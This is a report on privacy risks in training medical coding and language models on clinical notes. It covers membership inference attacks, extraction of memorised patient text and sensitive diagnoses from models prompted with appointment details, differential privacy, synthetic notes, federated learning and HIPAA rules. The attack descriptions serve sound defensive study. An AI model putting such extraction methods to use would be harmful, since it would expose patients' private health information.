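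*Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) argues that these attacks are a genuine threat only under strict and often improbable conditions. One condition is that the record is unique, since otherwise a match could belong to someone else with the same details. Discharge summaries easily meet this condition because hardly any two are alike. The other main condition, very high precision, is harder to meet. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 notes, 100 of them from the training set, and the attack flags 70% of the training notes and 23% of the others. It would flag 70 notes correctly and 207 wrongly, so about three out of four flags would be wrong.

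Training on a patient's records might also do harm without an attacker. According to *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), training a model on a patient's old records shifts its predictions on that patient's later records, even if the patient's health has changed. A coding model with this fault might keep suggesting a code that no longer applied to Ms Calloway. The fault might also let an attacker use a later note to detect that she was in the training set, without having the note used in training. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility on a coding model.

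### The patients an average can hide

An AUC of 0.79 is an average over many patients, and such averages can mislead. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) explains why by comparing two imaginary attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first is dangerous and the second is practically useless.

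An attack can also be less accurate on the records it rates most likely to be in the training data than it is overall. Carlini and colleagues' attack on an image classifier, which used only the loss, was right 60% of the time overall. But of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be in the training data, only 48% actually were. They therefore recommend reporting how many training records an attack finds when its false-positive rate is kept very low, such as 0.1%. Researchers now commonly use this kind of measure, according to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025). Sarkar and colleagues reported only the AUC and the advantage, so their results don't show whether their attack could identify even a few patients' notes with near certainty.

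Carlini and colleagues also developed a stronger attack, which takes into account how hard each record is to classify. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the target's record and some without, and notes the loss on that record each time. The attack then takes the loss from the real model and calculates a ratio:

Λ = p(this loss, if the record was in the training data) ÷ p(this loss, if it was not)

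A high ratio suggests that the record was in the training data. High blood pressure is easy to code, so a low loss on its code, I10, would be about as likely whether or not the model had trained on the record, and the ratio would be close to 1. A low loss on a code that models usually miss would be much stronger evidence. At low false positive rates, this attack found ten times as many training records as earlier attacks. The attack on the coding model used an older method, so its results are not an upper limit, even though the test favoured the attacker.

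Patients with unusual records probably face the highest risk. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) reports that the most vulnerable records are outliers, which differ greatly from others in the same class. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* builds on work by Knolle and colleagues, who found that membership inference against medical models could be almost perfect for some patients. Sarkar and colleagues tested only the 50 most common codes, leaving out diseases like Ms Calloway's.

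At one case per 30,000 people, a training set of 100,000 patients would include about three with Wilson's disease. A classifier has separate parameters for each code, and those for E83.01, the code for Wilson's disease, would depend heavily on these three patients' notes. Leaving Ms Calloway's summary out of training could noticeably change the probability the model gives E83.01 for that summary. But the Danish model never assigned a fifth of its categories, and a code that a model has barely learned may reveal little. An attack on a model with the full list of codes would show which effect is stronger.

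If a developer limits the model's list of codes to those that appear in the training notes, anyone who sees the list alone can tell that at least one patient had each condition on it.

### Can a language model repeat its training notes?

Early evidence was reassuring. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) filled the blanks in MIMIC-III with invented names and trained BERT on the notes. They then gave the model sentences about named patients with the condition left blank, and measured whether it ranked each patient's real conditions above others.

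For ICD-9 codes, the AUC was 0.61. Ranking conditions by how common they were, without using the name, gave 0.93. A second program, trained to predict a patient's conditions from BERT's vectors, scored 0.92, but it did slightly better without the patient's name, so it had probably learned which conditions were common rather than who had them. BERT was also no better than chance at distinguishing names in its training notes from other patients' names.

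Putting the patient's name in every sentence of the notes made little difference to most of these tests. It mattered when Lehman and colleagues had the models write text and picked out the 100 names most likely to come from the notes. With names in every sentence, 84 of the 100 belonged to patients, compared with 34 for a version of BERT never trained on the notes.

Lehman and colleagues still advised researchers to release only models trained on fully de-identified notes. Only 0.3% of the sentences in their notes mentioned a patient's surname, and BERT is not designed to write text. They warned that larger models and models built to generate text might leak more.

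Later work supported the warning about models that generate text. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, studied Me-LLaMA, a language model whose training data included the de-identified notes in MIMIC-III. They gave it the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether its continuation matched the original for at least 30 tokens in a row. This happened for 15.3% of passages, compared with 0.1% for a smaller version of Llama 2, the general-purpose model that Me-LLaMA is based on. De-identification had removed the names from these notes, but the model could still repeat the remaining text.

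They also fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health, which they had deliberately not de-identified. The task was to name the patient's diagnosis, so this is the closest of these experiments to a language model that assigns codes. After fine-tuning, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters repeated at least 30 tokens in 2.3% of cases when they gave it 50 tokens of a record and in 28.2% when they gave it 500. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 0% and 7.2%. Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 identifiers that also appeared in the patients' records:

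- 2,212 dates or ages
- 901 names
- 79 locations

De-identification would have removed many of these details, but not everything sensitive. In 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the originals, Li and colleagues found 98 sensitive details outside the usual definition of PHI, including substance use histories, family relationships and treatments. "Home with her daughter" in Ms Calloway's summary is a detail of this kind.

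Stopping training early would have reduced the memorisation but not prevented it. In another of the Yale models, the repetition rate had already risen considerably by the third or fourth pass through the data, but accuracy kept improving until the seventh, when the rate was 7.5%. Three more passes raised the rate to 11.6% and made the model less accurate.

### What an appointment reminder can draw out

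In these experiments, the attacker started with part of the patient's record. A neighbour or relative is more likely to know a few facts about the patient. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues tested what someone could learn from such facts in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026). They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family practices. The notes had not been de-identified, so they still contained names, birth dates and other identifiers.

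The researchers gave the model facts about a patient, had it write a note, and checked whether the note disclosed any of six sensitive matters: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion and HIV. In the table below, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how much higher the average AUC was for patients in the training data than for similar patients outside it.

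| What the attacker knows | Average AUC | Abortion | HIV | Gain from being in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| The same facts and the patient's name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| The same facts, the name and some of the patient's drugs | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Name, birth date, date of last visit, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

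Billing staff, household members or anyone who sees an appointment reminder might know the details in the last row. Given only these details, the model copied at least one 30-token passage exactly from the patient's own notes in 95.9% of the notes it wrote. The copied passages came from an average of 2.8 different notes, so details of one appointment led the model to reproduce text from other appointments.

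The comparison with patients outside the training data matters because a model can guess some diagnoses from general patterns. It might mention an abortion more often for a woman of 30 than for a man of 70, without having memorised anything about either. For each diagnosis, Ronaghi and colleagues chose 400 patients in four equal groups (with and without the diagnosis, inside and outside the training data) and matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. With appointment details, the AUC for abortion was 0.91 inside the training data and about 0.62 outside it. For HIV, it was 0.82 inside and about 0.50 outside. That difference is less certain because the match on sex was poor for the patients with HIV.

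Much of the text the model reproduced was harmless. In the test using appointment details, 36% of the memorised tokens came from templates, such as section headings and standard lists of symptoms the patient did not have. About 45% of the reproduced passages also appeared in other patients' notes. Passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient often came from text that doctors had copied from visit to visit, since 37.5% of them appeared in more than one of that patient's notes.

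The accuracy figures count only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis. For abortion and HIV, about a third of the notes did, averaged over the different amounts of knowledge. When the model stated that a patient had had an abortion, it was right 98% of the time, but about half of the patients in that test had had one, compared with 7.7% of all patients in the training data. If the model's error rates stayed the same, such a statement about a patient picked at random from the training data would be right about 80% of the time.

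The results do not carry over directly to a coding model trained on de-identified notes. De-identification would have removed or replaced most of the appointment details, so Ms Calloway's name and birth date would have matched little or nothing in the training notes. Ronaghi and colleagues did not test how much an attacker could still extract using other clues. They also attacked the model before any of the additional training that turns such a model into a finished assistant. That training might suppress copied text or make the model more responsive to requests for it.

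They deliberately chose patients for whom a leak would be serious. Everyone in the training data had at least one of the six sensitive diagnoses, so just finding out that a patient's notes were in it would have revealed something private.

### Two studies that found little

Two studies from October 2025 found much weaker signs of membership. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked Llemr, a language model that answers questions about patients' records in MIMIC-IV. They tested the attack on 10,000 question-answer pairs from the model's training data and 10,000 other pairs. The AUC was 0.54. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other pairs (100), the attack correctly flagged 1.46% of the training pairs (146).

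Rewording the questions and answers hardly changed the result, so an attacker would not need the exact text. Nemecek and colleagues describe the study as work in progress. They did not use shadow models, and they tested question-and-answer pairs rather than whole notes.

The other study, *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025), tested a model trained on MIMIC-IV patients' coded sequences of diagnoses, drugs, laboratory tests and procedures, without notes. The study's attack gave slightly higher scores to patients in the training data, but the difference was not statistically significant.

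Tonekaboni and colleagues also tried to distinguish memorised facts from ordinary medical inference. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, which is a reasonable inference. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts for a 48-year-old, with little information beyond a history of falls. They tested such cases by changing personal details, such as the patient's age, and running the model again. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model may have memorised that patient. In the two cases they illustrate, the predictions stayed similar for patients of similar ages, so the model was probably relying on general patterns.

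A hospital could use the same method on a coding classifier. It could delete every mention of Wilson's disease and trientine from Ms Calloway's summary, run the summary through the model, then change "ferry pilot" to "teacher" and run it again. If the probability of E83.01 fell sharply, the model would have linked the disease to her job. A colleague who knew about her job and her accident but not her illness might then discover the illness from the codes alone.

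### Why the results differ

The studies gave their attackers very different starting points.

| Study | Training data | Names in the training data | What the attacker had | Sign of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | Discharge summaries and codes | No | The note, and outputs for other notes of known status | Clear |
| Lehman and colleagues | Notes | Invented names | A patient's name | Little or none |
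| Li and colleagues, MIMIC-III | Notes and medical literature | No | The start of a passage | Clear |
| Li and colleagues, Yale | Inpatient records | Yes | The start of a record | Clear |
| Ronaghi and colleagues | Family practice notes | Yes | Appointment details | Strong |
| Nemecek and colleagues | Questions and answers about records | No | A question and its answer | Weak |
| Tonekaboni and colleagues | Sequences of codes | No | Part of a patient's record | Not significant |

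Some of the gap between the AUC of 0.79 for the coding classifier and 0.54 for Llemr is probably due to differences between the attacks. The attack on the classifier was trained on examples of that model's outputs, while the attack on Llemr used only the loss, the kind of attack that Carlini and colleagues found unreliable. A stronger attack on Llemr might reach a higher AUC.

The training data alone can also make a large difference to how well an attack works. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports results for one language model fine-tuned on two medical datasets. At a false positive rate of 1%, the same attack found 41.2% of the training examples from one dataset and 2.4% from the other. A low detection rate on one hospital's notes is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on another hospital's notes would be safe.

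Repetition probably explains part of the variation. The family practice patients had an average of 14 notes each, often with copied passages, and training covered every note three times. By contrast, Lehman and colleagues found few mentions of patients' names in the MIMIC notes. Hospitals where doctors often copy text from visit to visit, as in Taipei, may therefore face a higher risk.

What a model learns to predict can also affect how much it copies from its training notes. The family practice model learned to predict every next token in a note, including the diagnosis that followed a patient's name and appointment details. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned language models for coding, the first stage penalised only errors in the codes, so it did less to make the models memorise the wording of the notes. This should reduce copying, but none of these studies tested for it in a language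 model trained this way to assign codes.

Fine-tuning a model for coding does not erase what it memorised before. Li and colleagues found that, of the original training passages a medical model repeated before or after fine-tuning, it repeated up to 87% both times. Those passages came from clinical guidelines, not patients' notes. If models retain patients' notes in the same way, a developer who builds a coding model on one like Me-LLaMA, which was trained on hospital notes, also takes on the risk to the patients in those notes.

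## Which training methods protect patients, and what do they cost in coding accuracy?

Differential privacy is the only one of these methods with a mathematical privacy guarantee, but it has cut micro-F1 by 37% to 63% in tests on coding models that assign just 50 common codes. Synthetic notes, low-rank tuning and federated learning can reduce accuracy less, but none of them guarantees privacy by itself. Removing copied text causes little loss of accuracy and may even improve it, but its effect on leaks from coding models has not been measured.

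### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose a hospital trains the same coding model twice, once with Ms Calloway's summary and once without it. Training is partly random, so either run could produce many different models. Differential privacy limits how much her summary can change the odds of any outcome. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes S:

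P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the largest factor by which one record can change the probability of an outcome, so a smaller epsilon means stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for outcomes that break this limit. Researchers usually set delta at or below one divided by the number of records.

The formula also limits membership inference, whatever the attacker knows. If an attack wrongly flags a fraction f of the notes outside the training data, it can correctly flag at most a fraction e^ε × f + δ of the notes in it. The table applies this limit to an attack that wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the notes outside the training data, ignoring the tiny δ.

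| ε | e^ε | Largest share of training notes the attack could find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 403 | 40% |
| 8 | 2,981 | Nearly all |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually do much worse. Still, an epsilon of 6 or 8 is a weak guarantee on paper.

Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* that anything a developer makes from a private model's output keeps the model's privacy guarantee, provided the developer doesn't go back to the original notes.

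### How private training works

In ordinary training, the computer works out a gradient for each note, which is a list of numbers showing how to adjust the model's parameters to reduce its error on that note. It averages the gradients over a small batch of notes, adjusts the parameters and moves on to the next batch. The private version, DP-SGD, changes this procedure. Dadsetan, Soleymani and colleagues (2024) give the formulas in *Can large language models be privacy preserving and fair medical coders?*

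1. **Clip each gradient.** If a note's gradient g is longer than a limit C, the computer shrinks it to length C by multiplying it by C/‖g‖. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
2. **Average the batch.** In a batch of 32 notes, Ms Calloway's summary now contributes at most 1/32 to the average, however unusual it is.
3. **Add noise.** The computer adds a random number to each entry in the average, which helps to hide what her summary contributed.
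4. **Keep account of the budget.** Each step can reveal a little more about the notes. An accounting program calculates the total epsilon from the amount of noise, the number of steps, the share of the notes in each batch, and delta. The developer chooses these settings so that the total stays within the budget.

Training with differential privacy preserves accuracy best on common codes. Thousands of notes mention high blood pressure, and their gradients are similar enough that together they outweigh the added noise. Few patients have Wilson's disease, and clipping limits how much each of them can contribute, so their combined gradients can't outweigh it. Better engineering can't fully solve this problem, because a model that learned a code from one patient's summary alone would reveal through its behaviour that the summary was in the training data, which differential privacy is meant to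 prevent.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect outside coding. Private training made it much harder for language models to learn new facts, and moderate noise could stop them from learning a fact at all. A model that had already learned from public text that trientine treats Wilson's disease would have less to learn from patients' notes.

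### What it costs a coding model

Dadsetan and colleagues trained two medical language models on 8,066 discharge summaries to assign the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-III. When they trained with differential privacy at an epsilon just under 10, micro-F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.27 for one model and from 0.67 to 0.31 for the other. The gap in recall between male and female patients also widened, from 0.4 percentage points or less to about 3.5. The effect on gaps between ethnic groups depended on the model.

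Dufour and Duncan (2025) compared several methods on equal terms in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*. They used 44,778 training notes from MIMIC-III, the 50 most common diagnosis codes, and the same model with 1 billion parameters each time. They cut every note to its first 512 tokens. There were three private methods:

- **Direct private training** applies DP-SGD to the coding model itself.
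- **Private synthetic notes** come from a larger model, with 3 billion parameters, that learned to write notes through DP-SGD. The coding model trains only on the synthetic notes.
- **Private distillation** uses two such larger models as teachers. One writes synthetic notes, and the other scores how well each code fits them. The coding model learns to reproduce the scores. Both teachers train on the real notes, so each gets half of the privacy budget.

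The table shows micro-F1 for each method, with δ at 0.00001.

| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private distillation | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 38–49 hours |
| Direct private training | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 5–10 hours |
| Private synthetic notes | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 14–15 hours |
| No differential privacy | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 3 hours |

Distillation did best at the two looser privacy settings. Dufour and Duncan think this is because larger models tolerate noise better and a teacher's scores contain more information than yes-or-no labels. At the strictest setting, splitting the privacy budget left each teacher with too little to learn from. Loosening epsilon did not make the synthetic notes more useful, so their quality was probably the main problem. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference between 0.33 and 0.30 could be partly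 due to chance.

### What a score of 0.33 means in practice

The average note in this dataset has 4.5 of the 50 codes. Dufour and Duncan also report how many of the 50 yes-or-no decisions each model gets wrong. These figures suggest that, on a typical note, the distilled model at epsilon 6 finds about 2.7 of the correct codes and adds about nine wrong ones. The model without differential privacy finds about as many correct codes but adds only three wrong ones. A human coder using the private model would therefore have to reject about three times as many wrong codes.

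Direct private training barely beats the micro-F1 of a program that ignores the text and assigns the five most common codes to every note. Those codes appear 60,317 times in the 44,778 training notes, or 1.35 times per note, so the program's micro-F1 would be about 2 × 1.35 ÷ (5 + 4.5), or 0.28. The private models did learn something, because the program's macro-F1 would be only about 0.04, compared with 0.30 for both direct training and distillation at epsilon 6. On one common heart condition, the distilled model reached an F1 of 0.67, against 0.78 without privacy.

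Cutting the notes to 512 tokens removed about 83% of the average summary, which probably lowered every score. Dadsetan's unprotected models scored much higher, at 0.67 and 0.74. It is unclear whether longer notes would narrow the gap between private and ordinary training. Private training lowered Dadsetan's scores even more, but those models were trained on less than a fifth as many notes.

Neither study tested rare codes. On MIMIC-IV's much longer code list, the best ordinary classifier in Wang and colleagues' comparison had a macro-F1 of only 0.24, so private training could not reduce accuracy on rare codes by much. A private model would probably almost never assign a rare code such as E83.01 (Wilson's disease).

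Private training seems to reduce performance less on other medical tasks. *PrivMedChat* (2026) tested it on medical conversations, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered perplexity from 37.3 to 20.0, and private training lowered it to between 24.3 and 25.3, at least two-thirds of that improvement. But the private models also favoured the most common answer when choosing between categories, which is a serious fault in a coding model.

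A hospital can also avoid training on notes by prompting a large model instead. Shing and colleagues did this and scored 0.488 on MIMIC-IV without fine-tuning the model for coding. Their dataset and scoring differ from Dufour and Duncan's, but their model had to choose from a much longer list of codes. On current evidence, private training is hard to justify for coding when a prompted model is available. The hospital would still have to trust whoever runs the prompted model with the notes it codes.

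### How much protection the noise buys

Dufour and Duncan also ran membership inference attacks on their models. The attacks' AUC was between 0.49 and 0.51 for every model with differential privacy, which is no better than guessing, and 0.565 for the model without it.

This is weaker evidence for private training than it seems, because the attack barely worked on the unprotected model either. By contrast, the attack by Sarkar and colleagues on another coding classifier had an AUC of 0.79. Dufour and Duncan used only five summary measures of a model's output, such as loss and confidence, and did not adjust for how hard each note was to code. They also reported only averages, which can hide a few badly exposed patients. The results were about the same at epsilon 2 and 6, although the formal limit is 55 times looser at 6. Either the noise at epsilon 6 already hides nearly everything, or the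 attack is too weak to detect what remains.

The data split may also have weakened the attack. It placed each hospital admission entirely in the training set or the test set, but a patient can have several admissions. Some of the notes that the attack had to classify as new may therefore have described patients who also appeared in the training set.

The unprotected model used low-rank tuning, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. Here, that meant training about 530,000 parameters in a model with a billion. Dufour and Duncan partly credit this for the model's resistance to attack, because fewer trainable parameters leave less capacity to memorise notes. They did not attack a fully fine-tuned model, so the short notes or the large training set could equally be responsible. They advise against relying on low-rank tuning for privacy, and an AUC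 above 0.5 supports that advice.

### Does the guarantee cover a note or a patient?

Differential privacy is defined by comparing datasets that differ in one record, and in these studies a record is one note. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee applies to notes, not patients. A patient with several notes has weaker protection.

Suppose Ms Calloway has three notes in a training set with an epsilon of 6. Removing them one at a time applies the limit three times, so the factors multiply to e⁶ × e⁶ × e⁶ = e¹⁸, or about 66 million, and her epsilon is 18. The allowance also grows to δ × (1 + e⁶ + e¹²), which is about 1.6 with Dufour and Duncan's δ of 0.00001. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the formula no longer guarantees her any protection. More precise accounting might give her a better limit, but the published epsilon of 6 does not apply to her three notes together.

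Patients with long records are less protected. In the family practice data used by Ronaghi and colleagues, patients had 14 notes on average, and only 3.9% had a single visit. If each note has an epsilon of 6, a patient with 14 notes would have an epsilon of 84.

A developer could fix this by keeping only one note per patient, but that would discard about 22% of the summaries in MIMIC-III and 69% of the records in the Danish dataset. The developer could instead combine each patient's notes into one record before clipping. This keeps all the notes but limits their combined influence to what a single note has now, so accuracy would probably fall further.

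The guarantee doesn't stop a model from producing particular words either. In *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026) used differential privacy to train three language models on 1,304 notes containing realistic substitute identifiers, then had the models write new notes from key phrases. Even at an epsilon of 1, notes written by Llama 3.1 repeated identifiers from an average of 27 of the original notes, compared with 29 without differential privacy. For GPT-2, an older model, the average was 15 with differential privacy and 49 without it.

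Some of these repetitions may be guesses. In one original note, the patient worked at "Alaska Air". The key phrases included "continues to work at Alaska", and the model wrote "Alaska Airlines", which it could have guessed without seeing the note. The researchers think much of the repetition involved words the models had learned before fine-tuning.

In a test that is harder to pass by guessing, Wu and colleagues planted five invented sets of personal details in the training notes, repeating each 100 times. Without differential privacy, the model reproduced three of the five. At an epsilon of 8, it reproduced none, even though the formal guarantee offers no meaningful protection for details repeated 100 times. Private training can therefore protect patients better in practice than it formally guarantees. Developers should still remove identifiers before training, including from the prompts.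 In the 2026 experiment, leaving identifiers in the key phrases raised the number of affected notes from 27 to 293 for Llama 3.1 at an epsilon of 1.

### Synthetic notes

Wu and colleagues had more success with private synthetic notes than Dufour and Duncan. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 122,000 MIMIC-IV notes to write each section of a note from a list of medical terms. They included an option to randomise the terms because more than half of the notes contained a term found in no other note, as "trientine" might be in a small collection.

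A classifier trained on synthetic versions of real notes and tested on other real notes had a micro-F1 of 0.52 at an epsilon of 2, 0.55 at 5 and 0.52 at 8, compared with 0.57 when trained on the real notes. This small loss is weak evidence about billing accuracy, because the whole test used only 204 notes and sorted diagnoses into 20 broad groups, which is far too coarse for billing. Removing the privacy protection lowered the score to 0.49, which makes sense only as random variation. Physicians who read some of the synthetic notes also found medical errors, such as one note that called omeprazole, a stomach acid drug, an antibiotic.

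Synthetic notes generated without differential privacy produce more accurate coding models, but they can leak patient information. Sarkar and colleagues' 2024 attack worked almost as well on a coding model trained on notes that GPT-3.5 rewrote from key phrases (AUC 0.73–0.74) as on one trained on real notes (0.75). Cutting the number of phrases drawn from each note from as many as 1,000 to 250 lowered the attack's AUC only to 0.71–0.72. The coding model's micro-F1 barely changed, from 0.67–0.68 to 0.66.

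A rewritten version of Ms Calloway's summary must still mention Wilson's disease, the fractured wrist and the fall from a ladder for its codes to be correct, but those details also make the summary distinctive.

Cook and colleagues, at the health records company Veradigm and the data company Snowflake, made synthetic notes that were less closely based on individual patients. They first reduced real documents to descriptions of structure and writing style, leaving out patient details. They then picked a diagnosis code at random, added others that could plausibly occur with it, and had a language model write a note to match the codes. No synthetic note had to match a real patient's combination of illnesses, so this method should leak less patient information than rewriting real notes. But they did not test for leaks, and they relied mainly on instructions to the language model to keep identifiers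 out.

The effect on accuracy is also uncertain. Cook and colleagues' model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, scored an F1 of 0.70 against an answer key that the same process had generated. Clinical experts then checked the labels on 100 synthetic notes, covering advanced illness, frailty and social circumstances. Against the labels they approved, the model's F1 was 0.44. It found 86% of the approved codes, but only 32% of its suggestions were right. Cook and colleagues say that synthetic data cannot replace testing on real notes.

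### Training across hospitals without moving the notes

In federated learning, each hospital keeps its notes, trains its own copy of a shared model, and sends the trained parameters to a central server. The server averages the parameters and sends the result back for another round. In *Training a Deep Contextualized Language Model for International Classification of Diseases*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tried this at three Taiwanese hospitals. They used about 623,000 discharge notes with 17,745 different codes and ran 20 training rounds.

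Overall, the federated model had a micro-F1 of 0.61, while models trained at a single hospital scored between 0.25 and 0.54.

| Training notes | Tested at Far Eastern Memorial | Tested at National Taiwan University | Tested at Taipei Veterans General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far Eastern Memorial | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| National Taiwan University | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Taipei Veterans General | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
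| All three, federated | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Each hospital's own model scored higher on that hospital's notes than the federated model did. At National Taiwan University Hospital, the federated model scored 0.16 lower. But it worked reasonably well at every hospital, which matters most to a company that wants to sell one model to many hospitals. Chen and colleagues did not train a model on all the notes pooled in one place, so their results don't show how much federated learning itself reduces accuracy. Federated training took about a week, compared with two days for training at a single hospital.

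Federated learning reduces the number of places that hold the notes, but the parameters a hospital sends out still depend on them. In a classifier, each code has a learned vector w. For a note with vector v and predicted probability p, the gradient for w is (p − y)v, where y is 1 if the note has the code and 0 if it doesn't. Training therefore moves w towards the vectors of notes with the code and away from those of notes without it. If Ms Calloway is her hospital's only patient with Wilson's disease (E83.01), her summary is the only one that moves that code's w towards its own vector. Someone who compares the parameters before and after a training round might be able to tell that the hospital had treated such a patient, and perhaps learn something about her summary.

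Chen and colleagues describe their method as protecting privacy, but they don't report adding noise to the parameters or testing the model with attacks. The finished model could also leak information from the notes, like any other model trained on them. Hospitals can combine federated learning with differential privacy by clipping gradients and adding noise before they send anything, but they would then lose accuracy as described above.

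### Removing copied text

Models are more likely to memorise repeated text, and hospital notes contain a lot of it. *CARE* (2026) examined 500 hospital admissions and found that 19.9% of sentences repeated earlier text from the same admission. All but 16 admissions contained at least one repeat. Training only on discharge summaries avoids much of this repetition because most admissions have just one summary, but text can still carry over from one admission to the next.

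*Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) describes TRACE, a tool that removes repeated text. The records system Epic logs which templates and earlier notes staff copied from, and TRACE uses these logs to find copied passages. It also removes sentences and paragraphs that occur very often across a collection. This second method is the only option for datasets without copying records, such as MIMIC-III, but it is less useful for privacy because it mainly removes standard wording that many patients share. A revealing sentence copied three times within one patient's notes is too rare across the collection to be removed.

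Deleting a copied sentence from a note can remove the evidence for one of its codes. If a developer deletes "known Wilson's disease" from Ms Calloway's second summary because it was in her first, the second keeps the code E83.01 but has less text to support it. Dropping whole notes that nearly duplicate earlier ones avoids this problem, and in Taipei it made a coding model more accurate.

Removing near-duplicates also makes differential privacy more meaningful, because a fact that appears in ten of a patient's notes has ten times the epsilon of a fact that appears in a single note.

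## When may a United States hospital use or share notes to train a coding model?

An American hospital can generally train a coding model on its own notes without asking patients, as long as it uses the model for its own billing. It can also hire a company to do the training. Lawyers disagree about whether that company may then use the same notes to improve a product it sells to other hospitals, so de-identifying them first is safer. University researchers need the patients' permission, a review board's waiver, or notes without direct identifiers.

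HIPAA prohibits every use and disclosure of PHI that it does not specifically permit, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) points out. None of the permissions mentions training a model, so hospitals have to fit training into categories written for billing, auditing and medical research. The same training run on the same notes can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose.

| Who trains the model, and why | Usual basis under HIPAA | Must patients agree? |
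|---|---|---|
| A hospital, for its own billing | Health care operations | No |
| A vendor, for that hospital | The same, through a business associate contract | No |
| A vendor, for a product it sells to others | Disputed for PHI; open for de-identified notes if the contract allows it | Not if the notes are de-identified |
| A university, for research | Waiver, limited data set or de-identified notes | Only if none of these is available |

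### A hospital trains a model for its own billing

HIPAA allows a hospital to use PHI for its own treatment, payment and health care operations without the patient's consent. The definition of payment in eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* includes billing, claims management and related data processing, so it covers running a finished model on Ms Calloway's summary to bill for her stay. It covers training a model less well, because the activity must also relate to the person who received the care. Once her insurer has paid, training on her summary only helps the hospital bill for other people.

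Health care operations is a better fit because it includes general administration, quality improvement, auditing and cost management, and a more accurate coding model could help with all of these. However, a quality improvement study counts as operations only if its primary purpose is not to produce generalisable knowledge. A hospital that builds a model mainly to publish the results is doing research and has to meet the conditions for research.

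The hospital must also make reasonable efforts to limit the PHI it uses to the minimum necessary. The rule text in eCFR requires it to decide which staff need access to which information, and bars it from using entire medical records unless it can specifically justify doing so. A coding model needs the text of Ms Calloway's summary and the six codes, but not her name or record number, so the hospital has a legal reason to remove these identifiers even if the notes never leave its own computers. It is less clear how many patients' notes are "necessary". Edin and colleagues' Danish model kept improving as its training data grew to 1.8 million patients, and a hospital could cite this result to justify using all the notes it has.

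A hospital also cannot use notes in a way that contradicts its privacy notice or breaks a restriction it has agreed with a particular patient.

A hospital needs the patient's written authorisation for almost every use of psychotherapy notes, and the exceptions do not include training a model. A mental health professional's notes on what was said in counselling count as psychotherapy notes only if the professional keeps them separate from the rest of the record, so a psychiatric discharge summary in the main record does not qualify.

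Hospitals cannot easily pool their notes under these permissions. A hospital can disclose PHI for another hospital's operations only if both have had a relationship with the patient, and only for certain operations, which include quality improvement and fraud detection but not general administration. Hospitals in the same organised health care arrangement, a formal type of collaboration, have more freedom. Federated learning avoids part of the problem because each hospital keeps its notes.

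### A vendor trains a model for one client

A coding vendor that handles PHI for a hospital is the hospital's business associate, and the two must have a written contract. With a few exceptions, the contract can permit the vendor to do only what the hospital could lawfully do itself. Since the hospital could train a model for its own operations, it can authorise the vendor to do so on its behalf.

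The vendor must promise to safeguard the notes, use them only as the contract or the law allows, and report any other use it discovers. It must hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. If it fine-tunes a language model on a cloud company's computers, for example, it needs a similar contract with the cloud company. A hospital that knows of a pattern of serious violations by the vendor must try to stop them and, if that fails, end the contract where feasible.

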